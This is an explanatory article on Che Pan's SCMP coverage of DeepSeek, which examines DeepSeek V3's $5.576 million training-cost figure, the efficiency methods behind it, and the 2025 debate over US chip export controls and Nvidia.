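# Che Pan's coverage of DeepSeek and its compute-efficiency claims

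## Che Pan, DeepSeek and the chip rules before January 2025

Che Pan is a journalist who writes about China's semiconductor and artificial intelligence industries. Che joined the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, in 2020, after covering China's economy at the business publication Caixin. Reuters has since also published Che's work, including Che and Chen's *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (2026).

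On 28 January 2025 the SCMP ran two stories that Che co-wrote about the Chinese AI laboratory DeepSeek. The day before, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, had lost more than $600 billion of its market value. DeepSeek had said it trained a model close to the best American ones using fairly few chips, which Nvidia had deliberately weakened for Chinese buyers. The claim mattered for Nvidia's future sales and for American policy, since the United States had been trying for more than two years to hold back Chinese AI by restricting which chips China could buy. Che had been reporting on those restrictions for months.

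### What the chips do, and what the United States barred

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but they also suit AI models, which mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Training sets those numbers. A computer runs text through the model, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this over trillions of words. One GPU would take far too long, so engineers divide the work among thousands, which must keep exchanging results. The cluster's speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and on how fast data can pass between chips, which engineers call interconnect bandwidth. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. The numbers no longer change, and a single answer needs far fewer chips than training, though a popular service still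 needs a great many.

The US issued its first rule on these chips on 7 October 2022. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule barred chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. It covered the A100, Nvidia's best chip at the time, and its upcoming successor, the H100. US officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and Nvidia to need several years to design a new chip that stayed under one of the two thresholds.

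Nvidia had a quicker way to comply, using the fuses it builds into its chips so that it can switch off faulty parts after manufacture and still sell the rest. It blew fuses on A100s to reduce their interconnect speed to a permitted level, left their processing power unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800. It made the H800 from the H100 in the same way, with some minor redesign. The H800 had less chip-to-chip bandwidth than the H100 but the same computing speed for AI work. An H800 on its own was therefore about as good as an H100, but in a large training cluster H800s would spend more time waiting for data unless programmers found ways to send less of it or to keep the chips calculating during transfers. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on H800s at a cost of $5.576 million.

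Former officials told CSIS that people inside the US government understood the problem by December 2022, but the government did not fix the rules until October 2023, when new thresholds also barred the A800 and H800. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many of the two chips reached China during the year when sales were legal. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in revenue from China over that period, but this includes chips that few people use for AI.

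Nvidia responded with the H20. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an analysis of the Chinese debate over buying American chips, describes it as powerful enough to attract buyers and intentionally constrained to meet the US rules. Nvidia had to reduce computing speed, which it had preserved in the H800, so the H20 is a much weaker chip for training. It remained useful for inference, which often depends more on how fast a chip reads from its memory than on computing speed.

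The stricter rule had the side effect of encouraging smuggling. While the A800 and H800 were on sale, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle anything better. In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a US House subcommittee, Greg Allen said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Citing industry sources, he said large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024.

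### DeepSeek's start

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had cofounded in 2015 that uses AI to trade. High-Flyer paid for the laboratory and supplied its first computers. Such trading firms often run their own data centres, and Liang told a Chinese interviewer that High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The Financial Times, which CSIS cites, reported that by mid-2022 the fund owned more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres. Only four other companies in China had that many A100s, all of them large technology firms.

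High-Flyer had therefore bought its A100s before the first US chip rule, and the US could not use export controls to take them back. DeepSeek was also founded during the year when Chinese companies could legally buy the H800. The total number of chips the group owned by early 2025 is disputed.

DeepSeek's engineers also had practice working with slow connections. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), a DeepSeek paper, describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s. These were a cheaper version that plugs into a server's ordinary expansion slots and lacks the full set of fast links in Nvidia's own machines. The engineers wrote software to combine results across the GPUs efficiently and rearranged the network so that different kinds of traffic would not block each other. They reported 80% of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 system for less than 60% of the power and about half the construction cost. They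 built it this way to save money, but DeepSeek later needed the same kind of skill to work with the H800's reduced bandwidth.

### Che Pan's chip stories, October 2024 to January 2025

In the autumn of 2024 Che published two or three stories a week, mostly about chipmakers, sanctions and Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Some of the people quoted in them complained that US controls were hurting Chinese AI, while others complained that restricted technology was reaching China anyway.

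On 7 October 2024 Che reported, from two unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had informally told companies to choose domestic AI chips over Nvidia's H20, although no official ban existed. A week later Che reported contrary advice from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute affiliated with the industry ministry. CAICT had written that data centres could choose the A100 and H100 "if the conditions allow", and that those with a limited need for computing power could use the H20 or a domestic chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese think tank advises data centers to stick with Nvidia AI GPUs* (2024), CAICT's reason was the high cost and complex engineering of moving to Chinese hardware.

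"Stick with Nvidia" is stronger than what CAICT wrote and leaves out an important condition. The US had barred both of CAICT's preferred chips two years earlier. A data centre might still have A100s from before October 2022, but according to CSIS, the H100 has never been legally available in China. A state-affiliated institute was in effect recommending hardware that most of its readers could not legally buy, which suggests that it rated the alternatives poorly.

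Che published a longer story on China's data centres, *Tech war* (2024), between those two. It reported that more than 250 centres were complete or under construction by June of that year, and that China had 26% of the world's computing power, second only to the United States. Much of that capacity was underused. Helen Fang of the bank HSBC said that some government-backed centres sat idle because they were too small or too far from the big cities. Shan Zhiguang, a director at the State Information Centre, a government research body, blamed local governments for building to suit suppliers' sales plans when demand was still limited. His organisation had found a use rate below 5% on privately held servers, but that figure is for central processing units, the general-purpose chips in every computer, so it is weak evidence of how heavily the GPUs were used.

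In Che's story, export controls made the glut worse. Because Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, officials had tacitly ordered many government-backed projects to prefer domestic ones. Experts told Che that hardware from several Chinese brands is harder to configure, especially in clusters of more than 10,000 GPUs, the scale that large training runs need. China Mobile's new centre in Harbin ran on 18,000 domestic GPUs. A former manager at the AI company SenseTime said that domestic GPUs worked only with certain models, so a company that wanted to train or use a foreign model needed Nvidia cards and could not use the government's centres. On this account, China was short of usable computing power despite a surplus on paper. This shortage also suggests why a private stock of 10,000 matching Nvidia chips, like High-Flyer's, was more valuable than the national totals would imply.

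The complaint about leaks gained prominence later that month, after TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to see who made them, found silicon from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC is the world's largest contract chipmaker, and US rules had cut Huawei off from it in 2020. Che's 27 October story, shortened in The Korea Times as *TSMC tech in Huawei's AI chips raises questions about 'porous' supply chain* (2024), quoted Arisa Liu of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, who called the US sanctions "porous". TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and Huawei denied having made any chips through TSMC after the rules changed. Nobody had yet shown how the parts got there. Industry insiders reasoned that if China's leading AI chip contained Taiwanese parts, China still had trouble making advanced chips itself.

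The leak soon led to a new restriction. On 8 November Che reported that TSMC had told its AI-chip clients in mainland China that from the following week it would stop taking their orders for chips made with its more advanced processes, those of 7 nanometres or smaller. Che cited one unnamed person. The Korea Times' *US ordered TSMC to halt shipments to China of chips* (2024) supported the report and attributed the halt to a letter from the US Department of Commerce, but it also relied on a single source.

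The order hit Chinese chip designers who had no domestic alternative of the same quality. On the same day, Che quoted Zhao Haijun, co-chief executive of China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, as saying that US restrictions kept the company from taking full advantage of the demand for AI chips. His remark is more telling than most complaints about sanctions because SMIC had just announced record revenue, so he had no poor results to excuse. But when the US added 140 Chinese organisations to a trade blacklist in December, Che and a colleague, Ann Cao, found that some companies on the list had assured investors in their filings that they could manage the effects.

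By January, PowerAIR, a little-known company in Singapore, had emerged as a possible middleman in the TSMC affair. Three sources told Che that TSMC had ended its relationship with PowerAIR after checking its clients. Allen later testified that TSMC had made a "strategically significant" quantity of chips for Huawei through shell companies.

Finished Nvidia chips were also reaching China through other countries. On 12 December 2024 Che reported that Washington was planning a rule against this. The text that appeared two days later as Times of Oman's *US plans curb on countries' advanced semiconductor access* (2024) describes a cap on GPU shipments to particular countries and a worldwide licensing system with reporting requirements. It names Singapore and Malaysia as hubs for smuggling to China. By the SCMP's calculation, Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue had risen from 15.5% to 22% over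 three quarters, but such figures generally record where Nvidia sends the bill, not where the chips end up.

A trader in Shenzhen said the simplest method was to hire people to carry the chips into mainland China piece by piece. The trader was not much worried by the new rule and expected smuggling to increase from other Asian countries or directly from the United States. Smugglers have reason to sound confident, but the same trader said the price of Nvidia's 4090, a consumer card that the US also barred from China, had risen sharply in recent weeks because supply was short. If that is right, the controls were raising chip prices without keeping the chips out.

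Che's sources had expected the rule by the end of December. On 3 January 2025 Che reported that it might instead come in President Biden's last week in office. UNN's *The US may impose new restrictions on China's AI chips*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of the SCMP story, attributed the delay to US government budget problems that had held up expert review. The second forecast was close, as the administration had issued its Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technology by 14 January. Bicheno (2025), in *Outgoing US government upsets everyone with one last round*, criticised the framework as a rushed measure that seemed to harm everyone, including American allies. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, the day Biden left office.

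## What Che Pan reported in January 2025, and what the cost figure meant

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* put the loss in market value at $589 billion. *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative*, by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, reported that technology stocks together lost nearly $1 trillion that day.

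Che's own story that Monday was about a new flash memory chip from the Chinese company YMTC. Both of Che's DeepSeek stories came on Tuesday. Zhou Xin, Che and Ben Jiang reported that DeepSeek had gone quiet for the Lunar New Year holiday while Donald Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, commented on its success. A few hours later, before American markets reopened, the SCMP published an explainer by Zhou and Che, *What DeepSeek's success means for Nvidia and costly GPU-driven AI growth*. By Thursday Che had returned to covering memory chips.

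Che began covering DeepSeek only when the news about it involved Nvidia. Until then, colleagues had covered the company. Jiang reported in *China’s AI disrupter DeepSeek bets on low-key team of ‘young geniuses’* that DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December. Che's story that day was about the parts in a Huawei phone. The SCMP's DeepSeek topic page lists the paper's V3 launch story without an author, but the story is not in Che's author feed. Jiang and Perez (2025) followed it up in the new year with *Meet DeepSeek*. Neither the topic page nor Che's feed has a story on the launch of R1.

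### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

Zhou and Che wrote the explainer as answers to questions, starting with what DeepSeek had achieved. In the text another website republished in February 2025, they wrote that DeepSeek "claims" to have pre-trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in two months, with each chip costing about $2 an hour to run. They put the total at $5.5 million and 2.8 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour.

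The numbers come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours and multiplied them by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800, to get $5.576 million. Divided among 2,048 chips, the work takes 1,361 hours, or just under 57 days.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54 days |
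| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 days |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 2.4 hours |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 57 days |

In pre-training, V3 learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. DeepSeek reports 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly the 2.664 million GPU-hours in the table. Context extension then increased the amount of text V3 can handle at once to 128,000 tokens. In post-training, DeepSeek taught the model to give useful answers, first with example answers and then with rewards for good ones.

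Zhou and Che's figure of $5.5 million is slightly too low, and Jiang and Perez's $5.58 million is closer. The phrase about what each chip cost "to run" also omits that the figure depends on an assumed rental price. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting the same chips would have cost. At $3 an hour per chip, the same run would come to $8.4 million.

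DeepSeek also said that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to measure its contribution. Such work can be expensive. Before using 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek tried it on models of two smaller sizes, training for about a trillion tokens. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training probably don't cover the development of that model. The costs exclude salaries too, and Jiang counted 150 researchers and engineers on the V3 report, plus a data team of 31.

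The republished explainer does not mention the exclusion, although the website may have shortened the text. Zhou and Che called the $5.5 million the "total training cost". DeepSeek had used nearly the same words but stated the exclusion in the next sentence. Without that sentence, a reader could easily take $5.5 million for the cost of developing a model like V3 from scratch.

Allen warned Congress about the missing costs but overstated them. He testified that the figure covered only the final pre-training run and left out the computing for post-training. DeepSeek's cost table lists both post-training and context extension, which together come to $248,000, so the error hardly affects his main point that the figure omits hundreds of earlier experiments and can't fairly be compared with what American firms spend on developing a model. His statement would be correct for R1, since the $5.576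 million does not include the further training that turned V3 into R1.

### How DeepSeek reduced the computing

The figure was low even for the cost of a single training run. The Decoder compared V3 with the largest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Meta used 30.8 million GPU-hours, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek.

DeepSeek saved most by using a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of a language model passes every token through an attention step, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek split this network into 256 smaller ones called experts. A router scores how well each expert suits the token, picks the best eight and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. A shared part also processes every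 token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) notes that only 37 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, about one eighteenth, are active for any one token. This reduces calculation but not memory use, because the GPUs must still hold all 671 billion.

The router chooses experts again for every token in every layer, and nobody assigns the experts their subjects. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, therefore oversimplifies when it likens them to specialised models, one for maths and another for coding. It traces the design to a Google translation model of 2020 and to Mixtral, a French model whose paper appeared in January 2024, and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough.

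The experts sit on different chips, so if the router keeps choosing the same few, some chips fall behind while others wait. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on an adjustment, *b*, for each expert. The router picks the eight experts with the highest *s* + *b*, where *s* is the expert's score for that token. After each training step, the software lowers *b* by a fixed amount for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The model still weights the experts' outputs by *s* alone, so *b* affects which experts process a token but not how much each chosen expert's output counts.

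DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention needs. To relate a new token to earlier ones, a model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer. In a long conversation, these take up much of a GPU's memory. V3 instead compresses each token's information into a short list of numbers, stores it with a small record of the token's position, and reconstructs the keys and values when it needs them. This mainly makes the finished model cheaper to run, so it has more to do with the low prices DeepSeek charged than with the $5.576 million.

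DeepSeek trained V3 using 8-bit numbers for most of the multiplication, instead of its usual 16-bit numbers. This doubles the speed in theory, and saves memory. But 8 bits can represent very few values. Software normally scales a whole table of numbers so that the largest fits the range, and a single extreme value can then push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so an extreme value would affect only its own group. It used groups of 128 for the data passing through the model and blocks of 128 by 128 for the parameters.

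The H800 also loses precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a test with large tables, DeepSeek found errors of nearly 2%. Its engineers therefore moved the running total to 32-bit storage after every 128 elements and kept sensitive steps, such as attention and routing, at higher precision. In the trials on smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

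The last large saving came from having chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 GPUs in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel between servers. Without this overlap, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, which pairs two batches of text on each chip. One batch moves forward through the model to produce predictions, while the other moves backward to work out how the parameters should change. The chip calculates for one batch while it transfers data for the other, so the transfers add almost no time.

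The engineers also limited traffic between servers, where data moves at only 50 gigabytes a second, compared with 160 between GPUs in the same server. The router sends each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crosses the slow link to each of those servers once, and the faster internal links then carry it to the right experts.

Nvidia had slowed those internal links in the H800. DeepSeek coped partly by saving enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single multiplications across several chips and uses the internal links heavily. Allen cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who saw such design choices as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s. The evidence is good but not conclusive, because links between servers are a bottleneck for better chips too.

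Comparing V3 with Meta's Llama 3 gives a rough estimate of how much each method contributed. Llama 3 uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, about 11 times V3's 37 billion, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, some 15 trillion tokens. If computation is proportional to active parameters, Meta's 30.8 million GPU-hours would fall to 2.8 million for a model with V3's 37 billion, almost exactly what DeepSeek reported. On this estimate, mixture of experts explains nearly the whole gap, and the 8-bit arithmetic and hidden transfers roughly offset the extra communication that such a design needs. The estimate also makes DeepSeek's GPU-hour figure believable, because it does not require the H800s to have been unusually fast.

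### Whether DeepSeek could do without Nvidia

Zhou and Che also asked whether DeepSeek had shown that Nvidia's chips were unnecessary, and answered "Not yet". They relied on two remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which also appear in The Korea Times' *How tech start-up DeepSeek emerged as unlikely game changer* (2025), a shortened version of another SCMP explainer. In May 2023 Liang said the company had accumulated more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs. In July 2024 he said its problem was not money but the US restrictions on advanced chips. Zhou and Che credited the 2023 interview to the Chinese outlet LatePost, while The Korea Times and Jiang credit it to another Chinese outlet, 36Kr.

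Liang wanted more chips, so he had a reason to complain about the rules, but he made the second remark months before V3 could be used publicly as an argument against them. The stockpile is also useful evidence about the cost figure, because it was nearly five times the size of the cluster that trained V3 and left plenty of chips for the experiments that DeepSeek excluded from the figure. The consultancy SemiAnalysis later estimated the group's spending on GPU servers at nearly 300 times the V3 figure. Zhou and Che's answer gave readers some sense of the resources behind the cheap run, even if Zhou and Che did not connect the stockpile to the cost.

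Nvidia responded to the fall in its shares by arguing that its chips were still necessary. It said that DeepSeek's advances showed how useful its GPUs were, and that serving DeepSeek's users would take more of them. Nvidia had an obvious interest in saying this, but it was right that inference would require more GPUs.

Zhou and Che were properly cautious about whether DeepSeek trained with Chinese chips. They described this as one of the company's most guarded matters and mentioned signs that its hardware included Huawei's Ascend chips, though the republished text does not identify the signs. DeepSeek states in the V3 technical report that it trained that model on Nvidia H800s. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it used Ascend chips to train V4, a much later model.

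Zhou and Che also asked in the explainer whether American companies could learn from DeepSeek to cut their own costs. If they did, the two wrote, Nvidia could come under pressure. They quoted Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, who said DeepSeek's success challenged the belief that larger models and more computing power bring better performance. V3 supports Sun's point about computing power better than the one about size, because it has more parameters than Meta's largest Llama 3 but uses few of them at a time.

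American firms could copy DeepSeek's methods because the company had described them in detail, but it is less clear how much they would save. According to Allen, the firms already understood some of the improvements and had not published them, while others were new. The public could not tell which were which, so investors may have expected larger savings than the firms could still make.

### The claim about R1

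Zhou and Che had much less evidence when they wrote that R1 matched more advanced American models with "significantly lower training costs". DeepSeek had not published a training cost for R1, and the $5.576 million was for V3. OpenAI had not published one for o1, the reasoning model DeepSeek compared R1 with.

R1 started from V3, so its developers could reuse the expensive pre-training, but they still had to train it much further. In a passage that VentureBeat quotes, DeepSeek's researchers describe adjusting the V3 base model on thousands of examples and then applying reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. They used the resulting model to produce new examples, retrained the base model on them, and applied reinforcement learning again. In January 2025 nobody outside DeepSeek knew how many GPU-hours this had taken.

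The saving DeepSeek could show for R1 was in the price of using it. VentureBeat reported in a headline that R1 cost 95% less than o1, comparing what customers paid. Those prices reveal little about the cost of training, because they also depend on how cheaply the finished model runs and how much profit its owner wants.

It was still reasonable to guess from V3's cost that R1 had been cheap, and others did the same. The SCMP text in The Korea Times says both models were built at a fraction of the usual cost. Fortune (2025) wrote more cautiously that DeepSeek's training costs "appear" to be a fraction of its rivals', and warned that the company had not fully detailed them. Quartz avoided the guess by giving the $5.6 million figure only for the model released in December.

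## The 2025 argument over export controls, and reactions in China

Zhou and Che wrote that DeepSeek had not shown Nvidia's chips to be unnecessary. They left open whether the United States could keep those chips out of China, and whether trying had done more harm than good. American commentators were already arguing about both questions.

The week before Nvidia's shares fell, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued in the Financial Times that the controls had backfired. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, quotes Zhang as calling China's gains in efficiency "a direct response to the escalating export restrictions". A shortage of chips forces companies to use them more efficiently, which they have little reason to do when they can buy all they want. In February Zhang (2025) added that the resulting innovations would help Chinese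 firms challenge the American technology giants. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made a similar case and added that broad controls cost American companies sales abroad while doing little for American leadership in AI.

CSIS and the research organisation RAND replied that the US had mistimed its export controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China for a year. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim argued that V3 exposed gaps in the early rules but did not prove that better rules would fail. Heim and Huang wrote that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them ineffective. CSIS accepted some criticism of the first rules but rejected the idea that China no longer needed large numbers of advanced chips.

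Others thought cheaper AI would make chips more valuable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expected people to use AI so much more that total demand for computing would rise. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment (2025) applied similar reasoning to the controls. With more chips, he argued, DeepSeek could run more experiments, generate more training data and serve its best models to more people. Nvidia used the demand argument to reassure shareholders that it would sell more chips, and supporters of the controls used it to argue for keeping chips from China.

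### Which chips DeepSeek had

The case against the controls was strongest if DeepSeek had succeeded with a few thousand weakened chips. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the American company Scale AI, cited private information when he told CNBC that DeepSeek secretly had access to 50,000 H100s. Since the H100 could never be legally sold to China, his claim implied large-scale evasion of the controls.

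Chinese specialists disputed Wang's number. On 26 January the venture capital firm Shixiang held a closed-door session for dozens of AI researchers and investors. According to notes that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *DeepSeek: The View from China* (2025), participants dismissed the number and estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. A separate translation, Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, has the same figures. But the participants were relying on public information. They also assumed that DeepSeek had obeyed the export rules, which was the point in dispute, and concluded from this that it must have few chips.

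Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave the most detailed estimate in *DeepSeek Debates*, published by SemiAnalysis on 31 January. They wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s. CSIS, citing the estimate, lists the other 30,000 as H20s, but Patel and colleagues wrote of H20s on order, so some may not have arrived. They were confident that the group had spent more than $500 million on GPUs, and estimated its total server spending at about $1.6 billion and the servers' operating costs at $944 million.

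Patel and colleagues did not show how they reached these figures. CSIS says they cited anonymous industry sources, and they referred readers to SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market for more detail. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading, so the estimate includes chips that were not reserved for DeepSeek's researchers.

The estimate is compatible with DeepSeek's $5.576 million, because that figure covers only the rental value of the chips during V3's training. The $500 million is what the group paid to own many more chips, which last for years and are also used for much other work. If 50,000 chips ran for a year, they would provide 438 million GPU-hours, of which V3's 2.788 million would be about 0.6%. Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline figure "wrong" as the cost of developing the model, and compared using it that way to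 treating one item in a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

Reports also attached the number 50,000 to different chips, and they cannot all be right. BBC News cited estimates of between 10,000 and 50,000 for DeepSeek's A100s, and Mok wrote that the company had 50,000 H800s. Repetition of the number is therefore poor confirmation of it. The type of chip also matters a lot, since RAND puts the H20's computing performance at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. On that ratio, SemiAnalysis's 50,000 chips would have had the computing speed of about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang claimed. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek had the equivalent of roughly 20,000 H100s. His remark became public through a leaked transcript, which Cunningham (2026) examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and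 China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

The evidence on timing favoured CSIS and RAND, so V3 was a poor test of the stricter rules. Even the low estimate of 3,000 H800s is enough for the cluster that trained V3, and the group could have bought them legally, as it had the A100s. Patel and colleagues also attributed DeepSeek's large supply of chips mainly to the lag in the controls.

Nobody could show from public evidence whether DeepSeek also had 10,000 H100s. CSIS mentions Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on them, and adds that the company would have had good reason to hide this. Nvidia called the computing "fully export control compliant" in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*, but Nvidia was also defending its own sales. US officials made more specific accusations in June 2025.

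### Whether better methods replace chips

CSIS accepted part of Zhang's argument. DeepSeek had concentrated on methods that suit the H800, and limits on what it could buy made that research attractive. Participants in the January session also said that restrictions had made low-cost methods the main option in China.

CSIS objected that every leading AI company was already trying to use less computing power, because it saves money. DeepSeek's parent was working on efficiency before the controls existed. Lin and Heim added that if scarcity produced better innovation, start-ups with few chips should lead the field, yet the leaders were companies that had invested heavily in chips.

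V3's design supports these objections better than it supports Zhang. Mixture of experts, probably the main source of V3's savings, is older than the controls. It also increases traffic between chips, which is the H800's weak point. The controls help explain why DeepSeek worked to hide that traffic, but they explain less well why it chose a design that created so much of it. Still, a general shortage of chips may have made any saving in computation more attractive to DeepSeek than to a richer American company.

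CSIS and RAND also described DeepSeek's efficiency as part of a long trend. According to Lin and Heim, better algorithms have halved the computing needed for a given result about every eight months over the last 12 years, which amounts to 18 halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction. At that rate, an elevenfold saving like V3's over Llama 3 would take more than two years. V3 came out only about five months after Meta's model, which put it well ahead of the trend. But the comparison overstates DeepSeek's gain, because Meta had decided against mixture of experts, which other companies already used.

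The more important disagreement was about the effect of more efficient methods. If they only reduce the number of chips needed, a country with fewer chips can catch up. Lin and Heim argued that greater efficiency also lets a company with many chips build something better than before. DeepSeek had published its methods, so American firms could use them on much larger clusters. CSIS gives the example of Colossus, a supercomputer owned by Elon Musk's xAI, which had recently grown to 200,000 H100s. It also quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that companies spend the whole saving on training smarter models.

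Reasoning models such as R1 added another use for chips. They can give better answers by writing out longer chains of reasoning, which takes more computing for each question. Miles Brundage, who had recently left a policy job at OpenAI, pointed out that a company can also run a model on the same problem many times, or have several copies check each other's work. All of this computing happens after training, and DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure does not include it.

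The participants in the January session thought that a follower needs only about a tenth of the computing that a pioneer does, because the pioneer has to run all the experiments that fail, while the follower starts with a good idea of what will work. They thought DeepSeek had needed little computing partly because it was following OpenAI, and that it would need far more chips to take the lead. This supports the view that computing still matters. But if Chinese laboratories can copy each advance with a tenth of the computing, having more chips mostly gives the United States a temporary lead, which is a problem for anyone who wants the controls to secure a lasting one. Participants estimated China's delay at three to nine months.

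RAND's ratio for the H20 gives a rough idea of how stricter rules would have affected V3. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so the same work on 2,048 H20s would have taken more than a year. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in two months. That would have been much harder, but possible for a group with around 30,000 of them. Lin and Heim described the controls as constraints that add up over time, not an absolute barrier.

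The evidence from 2025 was therefore fairly strong that better methods make chips more valuable, and Liang's own complaints about the chip ban are consistent with this. That evidence could not settle Zhang's larger claim, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built without the controls. CSIS thought that China might already have been ahead of the US without them, but this is as hard to test as the claim that they helped China. CSIS also expected the controls to have their largest effects later, as American companies moved to far bigger clusters, a prediction that could not yet be tested in early 2025.

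CSIS's use of another remark by Liang is less convincing. He had said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and CSIS took this to be the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s. DeepSeek reported that it hid almost all of the H800's extra transfer time when training V3, so a penalty that large seems unlikely for that model.

### Whether cheaper AI needs more chips

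Nadella was referring to the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed that people may use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently. This does not always happen. If each answer from a model needs a tenth as much computing, demand for chips grows only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers.

CSIS thought this was certain to happen with AI. It noted that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their spending on AI chips and data centres by nearly 50% in 2025. These plans show that the companies did not expect to need fewer chips, but they are weak evidence that DeepSeek increased demand, because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had raised the company's forecast on 24 January, before Nvidia's shares fell. Chip rental prices are better evidence. CSIS reported that the price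 of renting H100s from Amazon jumped as customers began running DeepSeek's models, and Patel and colleagues also saw an effect on H100 and H200 prices. Even so, Patel and colleagues called the Jevons paradox "overhyped", though closer to the truth than the idea that the world had too many chips.

There was also evidence against a rise in GPU demand. In March 2025, James Mitchell, the strategy chief of the Chinese internet company Tencent, suggested that companies could manage with fewer GPUs, according to Wccftech's *Fewer NVIDIA AI GPUs Needed After DeepSeek*. Tencent had a reason to make do with fewer because its access to the best chips was limited, but it was also a very large buyer. The rise in demand was well supported for the first weeks after R1 but much less certain over several years.

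DeepSeek soon ran short of capacity. It suffered outages and stopped accepting new users, which it blamed on cyberattacks. CSIS thought a lack of chips was a far more likely cause. That is plausible, but it does not prove that export controls caused the shortage, since few companies could cope with becoming the most popular app in the US within days. OpenAI, which could buy any chip, later limited use of GPT-4.5 because it did not have enough GPUs.

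If demand was moving towards inference, the existing rules had a large gap, because Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China. Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser to RAND, called it "probably the best chip in the world for inference". Patel and colleagues estimated that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months. Lin and Heim wanted the US to ban the chip quickly, because a slow ban on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, had given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. News of that planned ban came out in July 2024, but the US did not impose it until December.

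CSIS also answered the complaint about lost sales. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so any it sold in China would have come at the expense of other customers, most of them American. While that shortage lasted, the controls cost Nvidia less revenue than Brookings feared, but the argument weakens once supply catches up.

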